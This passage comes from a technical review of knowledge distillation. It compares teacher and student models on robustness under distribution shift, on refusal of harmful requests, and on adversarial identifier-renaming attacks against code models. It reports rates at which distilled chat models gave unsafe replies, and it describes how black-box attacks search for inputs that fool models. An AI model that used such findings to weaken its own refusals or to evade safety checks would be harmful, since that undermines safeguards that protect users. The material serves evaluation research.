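| SUN09 | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| VOC 2007 | 51.9% | 53.1% |

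Distillation changed accuracy by about a percentage point or less on the familiar collections but raised it by 17.5 points on the new one. It also made students more likely to agree with the teacher on sketches and other unfamiliar versions of ImageNet pictures. The effect depended on architecture, with colour invariance passing less readily from a transformer teacher to a ResNet student.

Students can also acquire flaws in this way. Ojha and colleagues trained a student to classify faces by gender with roughly equal accuracy across races, then distilled it from a teacher that was more accurate overall but weaker on one race. The student's overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on that race, so its accuracy became less equal across races. Students also inherited some of their teachers' weaknesses to adversarial examples.

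### Teacher and student side by side under distribution shift

In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case, in which the student's training data contained no examples of some groups. The student learned to classify faces by gender from 500 photographs in which all the women were young and blond and all the men were older and not blond. The test set contained every combination of age, hair colour and gender. In a second task, the student trained on waterbirds photographed over water and landbirds over land, and was tested on both kinds of bird against both backgrounds. A third used sports photographed in new places. The teacher was CLIP, a large general-purpose image model.

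| Test | Teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, all | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Faces, worst group | 91.9% | 53.4% |
| Birds, all | 96.9% | 56.5% |
| Birds, worst group | 93.8% | 13.0% |
| Sports in new places | 95.7% | 37.7% |

The teacher and student disagreed on 2,351 of the test faces, and only 95 of these belonged to groups in the student's training data. On the birds, they disagreed on 49 images from groups in the training data and 779 from groups missing from it, although the test set contained equal numbers of each. A benchmark containing only groups from the training data would have missed about 95 per cent of the disagreements in each task.

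The narrow training data explain the student's poor results on the faces better than its small size does. When Popp and colleagues added generated faces to the training data, choosing ones on which the teacher was confident and an earlier student was not, the same kind of student reached 88.2 per cent on the worst group. A student trained on labels alone scored 57.8 per cent on that group, so the teacher's probabilities gave no visible help. This differs from the transfer that Ojha and colleagues found, perhaps because hair colour and age predicted gender perfectly in these 500 photographs.

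Language models show similar weaknesses. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) report in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. One of their students, a DeBERTa model with 71 million weights, scored 82.0 per cent on MNLI, the sentence-pair task it had trained on, and 78.3 per cent on a similar dataset. It scored only 52.3 per cent on HANS, where words shared by the two sentences often suggest the wrong answer and guessing gives 50 per cent. The student's drop alone does not show how far it fell behind its teacher, because a teacher's accuracy also falls on such data.

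Training the student on the teacher's outputs for several paraphrases of each example raised its accuracy on HANS to 61.0 per cent. Giving more weight to examples where the teacher's answers stayed stable across paraphrases added only half a point. In a question-answering task, training on paraphrases raised the student's score on one unfamiliar dataset from 28.2 to 51.9 but lowered its score on the familiar one from 70.6 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the less robust student.

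Few other direct comparisons exist. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student with 8 billion weights passed 9 of 44 unfamiliar tasks in one attempt and 11 in another, while its teacher passed 20. But the student had learned from only 37 of the teacher's worked solutions, so the gap may be due more to scarce data than to distillation itself. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods in which every method performed substantially worse under distribution shift.

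### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Benchmarks of mathematics or general knowledge contain no such requests, so a student can keep its scores on them and still refuse less often. Researchers usually measure refusal by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and having another model judge the replies. The figures here are the percentage of these requests that received an unsafe reply, so lower is safer.

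In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make student models safer by training them to imitate the replies of a model that refuses well. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, and the students were existing chat models that had already learned to refuse. The students were trained on the text of the teacher's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, without the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then tested all the models on 3,150 other prompts, and the teacher gave an unsafe reply to 3.1 per cent of them.

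| Student | Before distillation | After distillation | After distillation on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate was 1.9 points above the teacher's before distillation and 18.5 points above it afterwards. Runs with different random seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but the increase for Llama was not statistically significant. A student that copied the teacher's behaviour perfectly would have ended at 3.1 per cent, so the teacher's own unsafe replies can't directly account for the results.

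The Gemma and Llama students lost almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, a skill benchmark, but only the Gemma student became much less safe. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points for Gemma and 7.8 for Llama, while the rate of unsafe replies rose by 16.6 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Llama.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students became less safe by learning from the teacher's more nuanced replies, which discussed a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. An automated judge classed about a third of the replies as nuanced. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than before distillation, though Gemma was still less safe. But limiting the training data to refusals also removed about two-fifths of it, so a comparison with a random subset of the same size is needed to tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of replies.

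A model can also give few unsafe replies without being good at refusing. Before distillation, 87 per cent of Qwen's replies in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. Distillation made its replies more fluent, and as the share of these invalid replies fell, the share of unsafe replies rose.

Students can lose some of their tendency to refuse even when the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger models of the same families, using ordinary instructions, the true answers and the teacher's probabilities. They compared training text in a chat format, which has special markers where each user or assistant turn begins, with training text in a plain format that omits the markers. All the models in the table received the test requests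 in the chat format.

| Student and test | Before distillation | Trained without a teacher, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
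| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The increases are measured against each student before distillation, so they show that the students refused less often than before, but not whether they refused less often than their teachers. Distillation in the chat format also raised every student's score for following ordinary instructions, from 19.8–22.5 to 29.0–30.2, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the drop in refusals.

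The increases were often not specific to distillation. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose slightly more when it trained on the same instructions without a teacher, and both of Qwen's rates followed the same pattern. On HarmBench, however, distillation affected Llama and Gemma clearly more than ordinary training did.

The results of Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the combination of the student's and teacher's formats matters most, although they conclude that the student's training format matters more than the teacher's. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3 per cent when only the student used the chat format, 16.9 per cent when only the teacher did, and 51.4 per cent when both did. In all three model families, distillation in the chat format also changed the activations that distinguish harmful from harmless requests much more than distillation in the plain format did.

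The plain format's safety advantage depends on how users' requests reach the model, so it is not a dependable safeguard. When the researchers also removed the chat markers from the test requests, the Qwen student distilled in the plain format gave unsafe replies to 57.7 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, against 54.1 per cent for the student distilled in the chat format. Before distillation, the rate in this test was 44.9 per cent.

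## Teacher and student code models compared on unperturbed inputs

Testers can also compare the two models' outputs in detail on an ordinary test set, with the inputs unchanged, to find differences that accuracy hides. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, did this for models that classify program code. After finding that students were often easier to fool with adversarial attacks than their teachers, they built MetaCompress, a test framework that checks four relations between the outputs of teacher and student. Its most striking result is a 62 per cent violation rate, but that figure covers only part of one test set.

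### The models and their accuracy

The teachers are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models with 125 million weights each, trained on large amounts of program code. GraphCodeBERT was also trained on how data pass from one variable to another. Both models are fine-tuned here for two yes-or-no tasks. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two Java functions are equivalent. In vulnerability prediction, it predicts whether a C function contains a security flaw. The test sets contain 4,000 pairs of functions for clone detection and 2,732 functions for vulnerability prediction.

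Three methods shrink the teachers from 476 MB to about 3 MB, small enough to run quickly on a laptop. Each searches automatically for a suitable student architecture and then distils the teacher into it. *Compressing Pre-Trained Models of Code into 3 MB* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Compressor, which looks for the architecture that does the most computation within the memory limit. AVATAR, from *Greening Large Language Models of Code* (2023), searches about 10¹⁹ combinations of settings for a good balance of size, computing cost and accuracy. Training that many students is infeasible, so it trains 20 and uses them to predict the accuracy of the others. MORPH, from *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* (Panichella, 2025), also aims for students that keep their answers when someone renames functions and parameters in the code.

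In Compressor and AVATAR, the teacher learned from the labels on one half of the training data, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the other half, without labels. These students were trained purely for fidelity, on inputs that were new to the teacher, which had raised agreement in Stanton and colleagues' experiments. But the students are far narrower than their teachers and can't inherit whole layers from them the way DistilGPT-2 did from GPT-2.

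Awal and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Task and teacher | Teacher | Compressor | AVATAR | MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, CodeBERT | 96.7% | 95.5% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 96.5% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 61.7% | 59.2% | 60.6% | 59.4% |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 60.8% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 59.7% |

All but one of the students score within 3 points of their teacher. But the teachers themselves do poorly on vulnerabilities, given that random guessing would score 50 per cent.

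### Metamorphic and differential testing

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for related inputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 still knows that a sine function must return the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. Similarly, a model that detects vulnerabilities should give the same answer after a programmer renames the parameter "args" to "arguments", because the program still does the same thing.

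Panichella tested code models by having ChatGPT-3.5 replace the names of functions and parameters with synonyms, then counting prediction flips, the cases in which a model's answer changed. AVATAR's students had up to 440 per cent more flips than their teachers.

MetaCompress, by contrast, leaves the inputs unchanged and compares two models. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from conventional metamorphic testing. Their method is closer to differential testing, in which a tester gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and investigates any difference.

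Metamorphic and differential tests detect different faults. If teacher and student both correctly call a function vulnerable, but the student changes its answer after someone renames a parameter, a metamorphic test would detect the fault and a differential test on the original function would not. If the student instead calls the function safe under both names and the teacher calls it vulnerable under both, only the differential test would detect the difference. Because MetaCompress compares the models on unperturbed inputs, it provides no evidence about how the students respond to altered code.

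In a test of fidelity, the correct output for the student is whatever the teacher produces, so the tester can find it by running the teacher. Awal and colleagues, however, justify the metamorphic approach by the lack of a known correct output.

### The four relations

The first relation requires teacher and student to give the same answer, so its violation rate is the disagreement rate. The second requires their probabilities to be similar on each input x:

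KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x)) ≤ 0.5

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. In one example, the teacher gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the student gave it 0.51. The two models predict the same answer, but the divergence is 0.62, so the input violates the second relation.

The third relation applies only where the teacher's confidence, the probability of its top answer, is at least 0.9. On those inputs the student must give the same answer, also with a confidence of at least 0.9. The violation rate is

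1 − (confident inputs on which the student does both) / (all inputs on which the teacher is confident)

For the fourth relation, the tester sorts the inputs into B bins by the teacher's confidence. Within each bin i, the tester calculates the accuracy of both models and then averages the differences:

ECA = (1/B) Σᵢ |acc_T,i − acc_S,i|

The name stands for expected calibration alignment. A score of 0 means that teacher and student are equally accurate in every bin.

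The table gives the results for all twelve students, with ten bins for the last relation.

| Task, teacher and method | Different answer | KL above 0.5 | High confidence not preserved | ECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, CodeBERT, Compressor | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.017 |
| Clones, CodeBERT, AVATAR | 7% | 13% | 4% | 0.035 |
| Clones, CodeBERT, MORPH | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.002 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT, Compressor | 5% | 8% | 4% | 0.026 |
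| Clones, GraphCodeBERT, AVATAR | 7% | 19% | 3% | 0.063 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT, MORPH | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.003 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT, Compressor | 32% | 11% | – | 0.136 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT, AVATAR | 29% | 0% | – | 0.016 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT, MORPH | 33% | 15% | – | 0.133 |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT, Compressor | 35% | 21% | 43% | 0.092 |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT, AVATAR | 36% | 31% | 62% | 0.112 |
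| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT, MORPH | 36% | 23% | 49% | 0.094 |

### Why the two tasks look so different

Students disagreed with their teachers on 3 to 7 per cent of clone pairs and on 29 to 36 per cent of the functions tested for vulnerabilities. The clone detectors were more accurate, which left much less room for disagreement, so their lower figure does not by itself show that distillation copies them more faithfully. The table compares the measured disagreement with the limits set by the teacher's and student's accuracies and with the level expected if their errors were independent. Kappa measures agreement corrected for accuracy, and is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same items.

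| Student | Minimum | Measured | Independent errors | Maximum | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, CodeBERT, AVATAR | 3.6% | 7% | 9.7% | 10.2% | 0.28 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT, MORPH | 0.2% | 3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 0.57 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT, AVATAR | 1.1% | 29% | 47.5% | 77.7% | 0.39 |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT, AVATAR | 1.5% | 36% | 48.0% | 79.9% | 0.25 |

For the Compressor and AVATAR students, the difference between the tasks almost disappears once accuracy is taken into account, with an average kappa of 0.33 on clone detection and 0.31 on vulnerability detection. Only the MORPH students matched their teachers clearly better on clone detection, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.59, than on vulnerability detection, with 0.25 and 0.31. Because the disagreement rates were published as whole percentages, the clone kappas could be off by up to about 0.07, which is too little to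 account for MORPH's higher clone kappas.

The disagreement on vulnerabilities is still a difference in behaviour. Each question has only two possible answers, so every changed answer is either a gain or a loss. AVATAR's student of GraphCodeBERT got about 510 functions wrong that the teacher got right, and about 470 right that the teacher got wrong, a net loss of about 40.

The comparison has no baseline for how much a model's answers change with the random seed alone. Awal and colleagues fixed the seeds and argue that the differences therefore can't come from chance, but a fixed seed only makes a result repeatable. To get that baseline, they would have to fine-tune the teacher again with a different seed and count how often the two copies disagree.

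As an approximate rule, two separately trained networks disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. By this rule, a retrained teacher would differ from the original on 38 or 39 per cent of the vulnerability questions, slightly more than any of the students did. On clones it would differ on 3 or 4 per cent, about as often as MORPH's students and half as often as AVATAR's. The true rates may be lower, because two copies of CodeBERT begin fine-tuning from the same pre-trained weights. Until someone measures how often the original and retrained teachers disagree, the 36 per cent can't be attributed to compression.

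### A lenient limit on divergence

Awal and colleagues took the KL limit of 0.5 from methods for two-class problems, where 0.5 is the usual cut-off for a probability. KL divergence is not a probability and has no upper limit, so 0.5 has no special meaning for it.

The limit is also too high to detect many reversed answers. If the teacher gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.4, their answers are opposite but the divergence is only 0.08. With two classes, a divergence below 0.5 guarantees the same answer only if the teacher's confidence is above about 95 per cent. AVATAR's student of CodeBERT gave a different answer from its teacher on 29 per cent of the functions, yet its violation rate for the second relation was 0 per cent.

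The divergences are probably low mainly because the CodeBERT teacher had low confidence. On vulnerabilities its confidence never reached 0.8, which is also why the third relation has no results for it. The low divergences don't mean that CodeBERT's students were better copies than the students of GraphCodeBERT, which was sometimes much more confident.

### What the 62 per cent counts

The highest violation rate is 62 per cent, for AVATAR's student of GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability detection. The third relation ignores every input on which the teacher's confidence is below 0.9, so this rate is not a share of the whole test set. Awal and colleagues do not report how many inputs remain. If there were 50, the student would have failed on 31, or about 1 per cent of the 2,732 functions in the test set, and if there were 1,000, it would have failed on 620, or 23 per cent. The count may be recoverable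 from the data they released with the paper.

Not every violation involves a different answer, since a student also fails if its confidence is 0.89 where the teacher's is 0.90. But the exact cut-off has little effect on the total. Lowering it to 0.8 for both models changes the violation rate only from 62 to 60 per cent. Awal and colleagues report that the students of GraphCodeBERT were often much less confident than their teacher on this task, which is an important change for a pipeline that acts only on confident answers. The lower confidence may even be an improvement, because a teacher that is right only 61 per cent of the time could easily be overconfident.

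The third relation can't detect the opposite change, in which a student is confident where its teacher was unsure. AVATAR's student of GraphCodeBERT appears to have changed in this way on clones. The divergence was above 0.5 on 19 per cent of the pairs. Changed answers can account for at most 7 of those 19 percentage points. Unchanged answers given with much less confidence can account for at most another 3, because a divergence above 0.5 would then also violate the third relation. On the remaining 9 per cent of pairs, the student must have given the same answer as the teacher with much more confidence. Rounding in the published figures could reduce this to 7 or 8 per cent. Awal and colleagues overlook this case, because they report the highest divergence violation rate for clones as 13 per cent, although their chart shows 19.

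### A calibration measure without the student's confidence

The fourth relation is supposed to compare the calibration of teacher and student, but its formula doesn't use the student's confidence. The tester sorts the inputs by the teacher's confidence and then uses only the student's answers. Suppose a student copies every answer of its teacher but always states a confidence of 0.51. Its ECA is 0, a perfect score, although its confidence is useless. To compare calibration, the tester would have to sort each model's answers by that model's own confidence and compare the two results.

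ECA can also miss changed answers, because gains and losses within a bin cancel out. Calculating ECA also requires the true labels, which undermines the claim that MetaCompress can work without them.

ECA shows whether the student loses or gains accuracy on inputs where the teacher has a particular level of confidence. For example, Compressor's student of CodeBERT is only 2.5 points less accurate than its teacher on vulnerabilities overall, but its ECA score of 0.136 corresponds to an average gap of 13.6 points per bin. This may mean that the student fails on a particular kind of input, but the formula weights every bin equally, so a few inputs in a nearly empty bin can have a large effect on the score.

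The published scores also have problems. Awal and colleagues write that every student scored below 0.04 on clones, but their table gives 0.063 for AVATAR's student of GraphCodeBERT. Eight of the twelve scores are also the same to three decimal places with 10, 15 and 20 bins. Under the published formula, redrawing the bins should nearly always change the average at least slightly. Weighting each bin by its number of inputs could make the scores this stable, but then no score could be smaller than the overall accuracy gap. MORPH's student of CodeBERT has a score of 0.002 on clones and an accuracy gap of 0.010. The software may therefore calculate something different from either formula, and the ECA scores are the weakest part of the results.

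### Whether the students learned from these teachers

A test of fidelity should compare a student with the model it was trained to copy. Awal and colleagues fine-tuned their own teachers but downloaded students released by the developers of the three methods. The public software package from Shi and colleagues includes the fine-tuning code and all the compressed models, but its description lists no fine-tuned teachers. The students therefore probably learned from other fine-tuned copies of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

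The accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. *Greening Large Language Models of Code* reports 96.10 per cent on clones for the CodeBERT teacher and 61.57 per cent on vulnerabilities for the GraphCodeBERT teacher, compared with 96.7 and 60.8 per cent in the later tests. But a single released model's score can vary as much between tests. Compressor's student of GraphCodeBERT scored 92.15 per cent on clones when AVATAR's developers tested the released version, and 93.9 per cent when Awal and colleagues did. Differences in software or data handling could explain both discrepancies.

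If the students were compared with different copies of their teachers from the ones that trained them, the measured disagreement includes disagreement between the copies. Suppose a student differs from its actual teacher on 10 per cent of the vulnerability questions, and that teacher differs from a second copy on 30 per cent. With two possible answers, the student differs from the second copy whenever exactly one of these differences occurs. If the differences are independent, that is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34 per cent of the questions. A student fairly faithful to its own teacher would then have a disagreement rate in the range that Awal and colleagues measured. Real differences would probably overlap more, because both would tend to fall on questions where the models are unsure, but the choice of teacher could still account for much of the result.

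In clone detection this effect should be smaller, since two teachers that are each about 96.5 per cent accurate can differ on at most about 7 per cent of the pairs. The differences between methods on that task are also harder to explain by the choice of teacher, because AVATAR's students disagreed with the same two comparison teachers more than twice as often as MORPH's did. Some of that gap, though, comes from the lower accuracy of AVATAR's students.

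Researchers could settle the question by distilling new students from the teachers used in the comparison, fine-tuning each teacher a second time with another seed, and measuring how often the student and the second teacher each disagree with the original teacher. This would take little computing time. With AVATAR, distilling a student takes less than 20 minutes on one GPU once the architecture is known.

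## Adversarial attacks on teachers and students

A benchmark tests a model on only one version of each input. An adversarial attack starts from that version and searches similar ones for one that the model gets wrong. For example, if a function has five variable names and an attacker has 30 alternatives for each, there are 31⁵ versions of the function, or about 28.6 million, and they all do the same thing when run. The teacher and student can both be right about the one version in the benchmark, while the student gets far more of the others wrong than the teacher does.

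### How the attacks search

An attacker can alter an image by shifting every pixel slightly. Code allows less freedom, because one wrong character can stop it from running. Attacks on code models therefore usually rename identifiers, which are the names of variables and functions. The new names must obey the rules of the language and leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so that the right answer stays the same. Attacks on ordinary text replace words with near-synonyms, so it is harder to guarantee that the meaning has not changed.

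Most of these are black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs. A typical attack replaces a name, checks whether the model's confidence in the right answer has fallen, and builds on the replacements that lowered it most. Three attacks on code models differ mainly in how they choose the names:

- ALERT proposes names that fit the surrounding code. It first takes the best replacement at each step, then uses a genetic algorithm to combine and vary whole sets of replacements.
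- The Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM) makes random replacements for up to 100 rounds and tends to accept those that bring the model closer to an error.
- WIR-Random ranks the names by their influence on the prediction, then replaces them in that order with random ones.

In an example from *MoEKD* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2026), a teacher and its student both correctly called a function vulnerable, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51. After an attacker renamed "off" to "addr" and "sig" to "tag", the probabilities fell to 0.79 and 0.41, so only the student's answer changed.

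Yet the student reacted less to the new names than the teacher. The right answer's logit lead fell by 3.3 for the teacher and by 0.4 for the student, which started with almost no lead. An attack can succeed because a model is very sensitive to changes or because it was barely right to begin with. In the second case, comparing the two models' confidence on the original function would have revealed this weakness without any attack.

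### Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the items that the model gets right before the attack:

ASR = (items right before the attack and wrong after it) / (items right before the attack)

After-attack accuracy is the share of all items that the model still gets right. If the attacker tries every item that the model got right, the two are related by

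after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Suppose a model gets 960 of 1,000 items right and an attack turns 240 of those into errors. The attack success rate is 25 per cent and the after-attack accuracy is 72 per cent.

Both measures can make a model look more robust than it is. An attack can fail even when a damaging change exists, because the search may not find it. A model that ignores its input and always answers "safe" has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the clean accuracy. The rate also doesn't measure how large the changes were, because these attacks limit the number of attempts more strictly than the distance from the original.

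### Attacks on code models

Awal and colleagues ran the three attacks on the CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT teachers and on the students made by AVATAR and MORPH. The students' accuracy on unaltered code was within 4 points of their teachers'. Unlike AVATAR, MORPH also trains students to withstand renaming. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Task and teacher | Attack | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
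|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, CodeBERT | ALERT | 16.9% | 48.6% | 33.2% |
| | MHM | 32.2% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| | WIR-Random | 29.3% | 56.8% | 30.9% |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 15.6% | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| | MHM | 54.5% | 56.8% | 52.5% |
| | WIR-Random | 55.8% | 54.7% | 43.6% |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | ALERT | 59.3% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| | MHM | 64.1% | 90.8% | 79.9% |
| | WIR-Random | 42.2% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
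| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 79.6% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
| | MHM | 83.9% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| | WIR-Random | 83.4% | 84.7% | 89.4% |

According to the paper's summary, the student's performance drop is "up to 285% greater" than the teacher's. This figure appears to come from the first row, where ALERT succeeded against 16.9 per cent of the teacher's correct answers and 48.6 per cent of the AVATAR student's. The student's rate is 2.9 times the teacher's, or about 190 per cent greater. A rate 285 per cent greater would be 65 per cent. The paper's discussion of this case correctly describes the drop as approximately three times as great. The attack reduces the teacher's accuracy from 96.7 to about 80 per cent and the student's from 93.1 to about 48 per cent.

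That is still a large gap between two models that differ by 3.6 points on the benchmark. The successful ALERT attacks renamed about 11 per cent of the identifiers for both models, so harsher changes to the student's inputs do not seem to explain the gap. The MHM results are less comparable, because the successful attacks renamed 20 per cent of the identifiers for the teacher and 34 per cent for the AVATAR student.

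Students did better than their teachers in four of the 24 comparisons. Three were in clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where the MORPH student had lower rates under MHM and WIR-Random, and the AVATAR student had a slightly lower rate under WIR-Random. (The paper's text lists MHM for the AVATAR student, but its chart shows WIR-Random.) The fourth difference was 0.1 points, effectively a tie. Only the MORPH student's 12-point lead under WIR-Random is clearly too large to be chance.

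The results for that student also depend heavily on the choice of attack. ALERT succeeded against it more than twice as often as against its teacher, while WIR-Random succeeded less often. Studies also differ on which attack is strongest. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports an average success rate of 57.8 per cent for MHM, almost three times ALERT's. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced ALERT, reports that ALERT beat a modified MHM by 18 points on one CodeBERT task. The difference is partly because MHM can use names that look out of place, while ALERT looks for names a programmer might choose. A claim that a student is less robust than its teacher is therefore much more reliable when several attacks support it, as they do for the AVATAR students of CodeBERT.

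### Clean comparisons did not predict the gap under attack

The same models went through the MetaCompress tests on unaltered code. The table compares the two sets of results for vulnerability detection, with success rates averaged over the three attacks.

| Student | Different answer, clean code | KL above 0.5, clean code | Teacher's average ASR | Student's average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, AVATAR | 29% | 0% | 55% | 90% |
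| CodeBERT, MORPH | 33% | 15% | 55% | 73% |
| GraphCodeBERT, MORPH | 36% | 23% | 82% | 88% |
| GraphCodeBERT, AVATAR | 36% | 31% | 82% | 83% |

The student that matched its teacher most closely on clean code differed from it most under attack, while the student with the most violations on clean code had almost the same attack success rate as its teacher. Four students are too few to establish a rule, and the GraphCodeBERT teacher was already so fragile that its students could not do much worse. But the table shows that agreement on clean inputs, even with similar probabilities, does not guarantee similar robustness.

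It also shows that similar robustness doesn't prove that a student has copied its teacher's behaviour. AVATAR's student of GraphCodeBERT had nearly the same attack success rate as its teacher, but the two models gave different answers on 36 per cent of the original functions.

Confidence was a poor guide too, since the CodeBERT teacher was harder to attack than the more confident GraphCodeBERT teacher.

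Each model was attacked only on the functions it got right, so the teacher and student were tested on partly different sets. For CodeBERT and its AVATAR student, the accuracies and disagreement rate imply that the other model got about a quarter of each set wrong. Restricting the comparison to functions that both models got right would remove this difference. The difference matters much less in clone detection, where both models were right on about 91 per cent of all pairs.

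Awal and colleagues conclude that the students fail to copy their teachers' "predictive behavior and internal representations". The attacks support the claim about behavior, but the claim about representations is an inference, because the researchers did not compare activations or circuits in any of the models. The students had probably learned from other fine-tuned copies of these teachers, so some of the gap between students and teachers may reflect differences between copies.

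### Equal clean accuracy and a much larger gap

The same three researchers had already run a broader comparison, *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025), in which teacher and student matched more closely on clean accuracy. They pruned, quantised and distilled models of code, then attacked them with the same three methods and a fourth, BeamAttack, which also renames identifiers. They applied Compressor to CodeBERT themselves. The original and the distilled student both scored 96 per cent on clone detection and 98 per cent on a different, easier vulnerability test.

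On the clone task, the ALERT attack succeeded against 15.9 per cent of the original model's correct answers and 97.1 per cent of the student's. On the vulnerability task, the rates were 7.6 and 56.9 per cent. BeamAttack gave similar results. The paper gives conflicting rates for the original model under MHM and WIR-Random, but the student was easier to fool whichever rates are correct.

The researchers compared each compressed model with its original under every attack. The distilled student was not more robust than its original in any of eight comparisons. Pruned models were more robust in 12 per cent of 36 comparisons, and quantised models in 22 per cent of 36. The researchers required pruned and quantised models to stay within 5 per cent of the original's clean accuracy, so a drop in ordinary performance is unlikely to explain most of the results.

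This is some of the strongest evidence that models with equal accuracy can differ in robustness, but it is weaker evidence that distillation causes the difference. Compressor shrinks CodeBERT drastically, and neither set of experiments included an equally small model trained on labels alone. Without that control, we can't tell whether the student became fragile because it learned from a teacher or because it was so small.

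### A control for size

Xu and colleagues included such a control in their 2021 tests of BERT. They made two six-layer models from the first half of a twelve-layer teacher, so both had the same size, architecture and starting weights. They trained one on labels and the other only to match the teacher's probabilities.

They attacked each model with TextFooler, which queries the model and replaces words while taking account of their part of speech. They also measured fidelity in two ways. Label loyalty is top-1 agreement with the teacher, as a percentage. Probability loyalty compares the full distributions p and q:

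probability loyalty = 1 − √JS(p, q)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of p and q from the midpoint between them:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the midpoint is 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. The divergence is 0.069, and its square root is 0.26. Subtracting this from 1 gives a probability loyalty of 0.74, or 74 on a scale where identical distributions score 100.

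The table gives the results on MNLI, with clean accuracy on the first half of the test.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 12 layers | 84.5% | 100 | 100 | 8.1% |
| 6 layers, trained on labels | 81.1% | 87.7 | 84.9 | 4.4% |
| 6 layers, distilled | 81.1% | 89.2 | 89.5 | 6.2% |
| 6 layers, gradual replacement | 81.8% | 88.1 | 82.5 | 8.3% |
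| 12 layers, attention heads pruned | 80.9% | 87.8 | 85.5 | 9.1% |

After the attack, accuracy is 8.1 per cent for the teacher, 6.2 per cent for the distilled model and 4.4 per cent for the control, an equally small model trained on labels. Halving the depth and retraining on labels lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and distillation recovered about half of that. Comparing the distilled model only with its teacher would therefore make distillation seem to reduce robustness. The number of queries the attack needed follows the same order, at 90 for the teacher, 80 for the distilled model and 78 for the control.

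The gaps are small in absolute terms because TextFooler defeated all these models almost completely. About 10 of every 100 correct answers survived the attack for the teacher, 8 for the distilled student and 5 for the control, but these differences were far larger than the variation over three runs. If the code models behave the same way, much of their gap may come from size, and distillation may even narrow it. This remains a guess until someone attacks a tiny code model trained on labels.

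Size can't be the whole explanation, because the model made by gradually replacing BERT's layers with more compact ones also has six layers and was as robust as the teacher. That model had the lowest probability loyalty in the table, so the most faithful small model was not the most robust.

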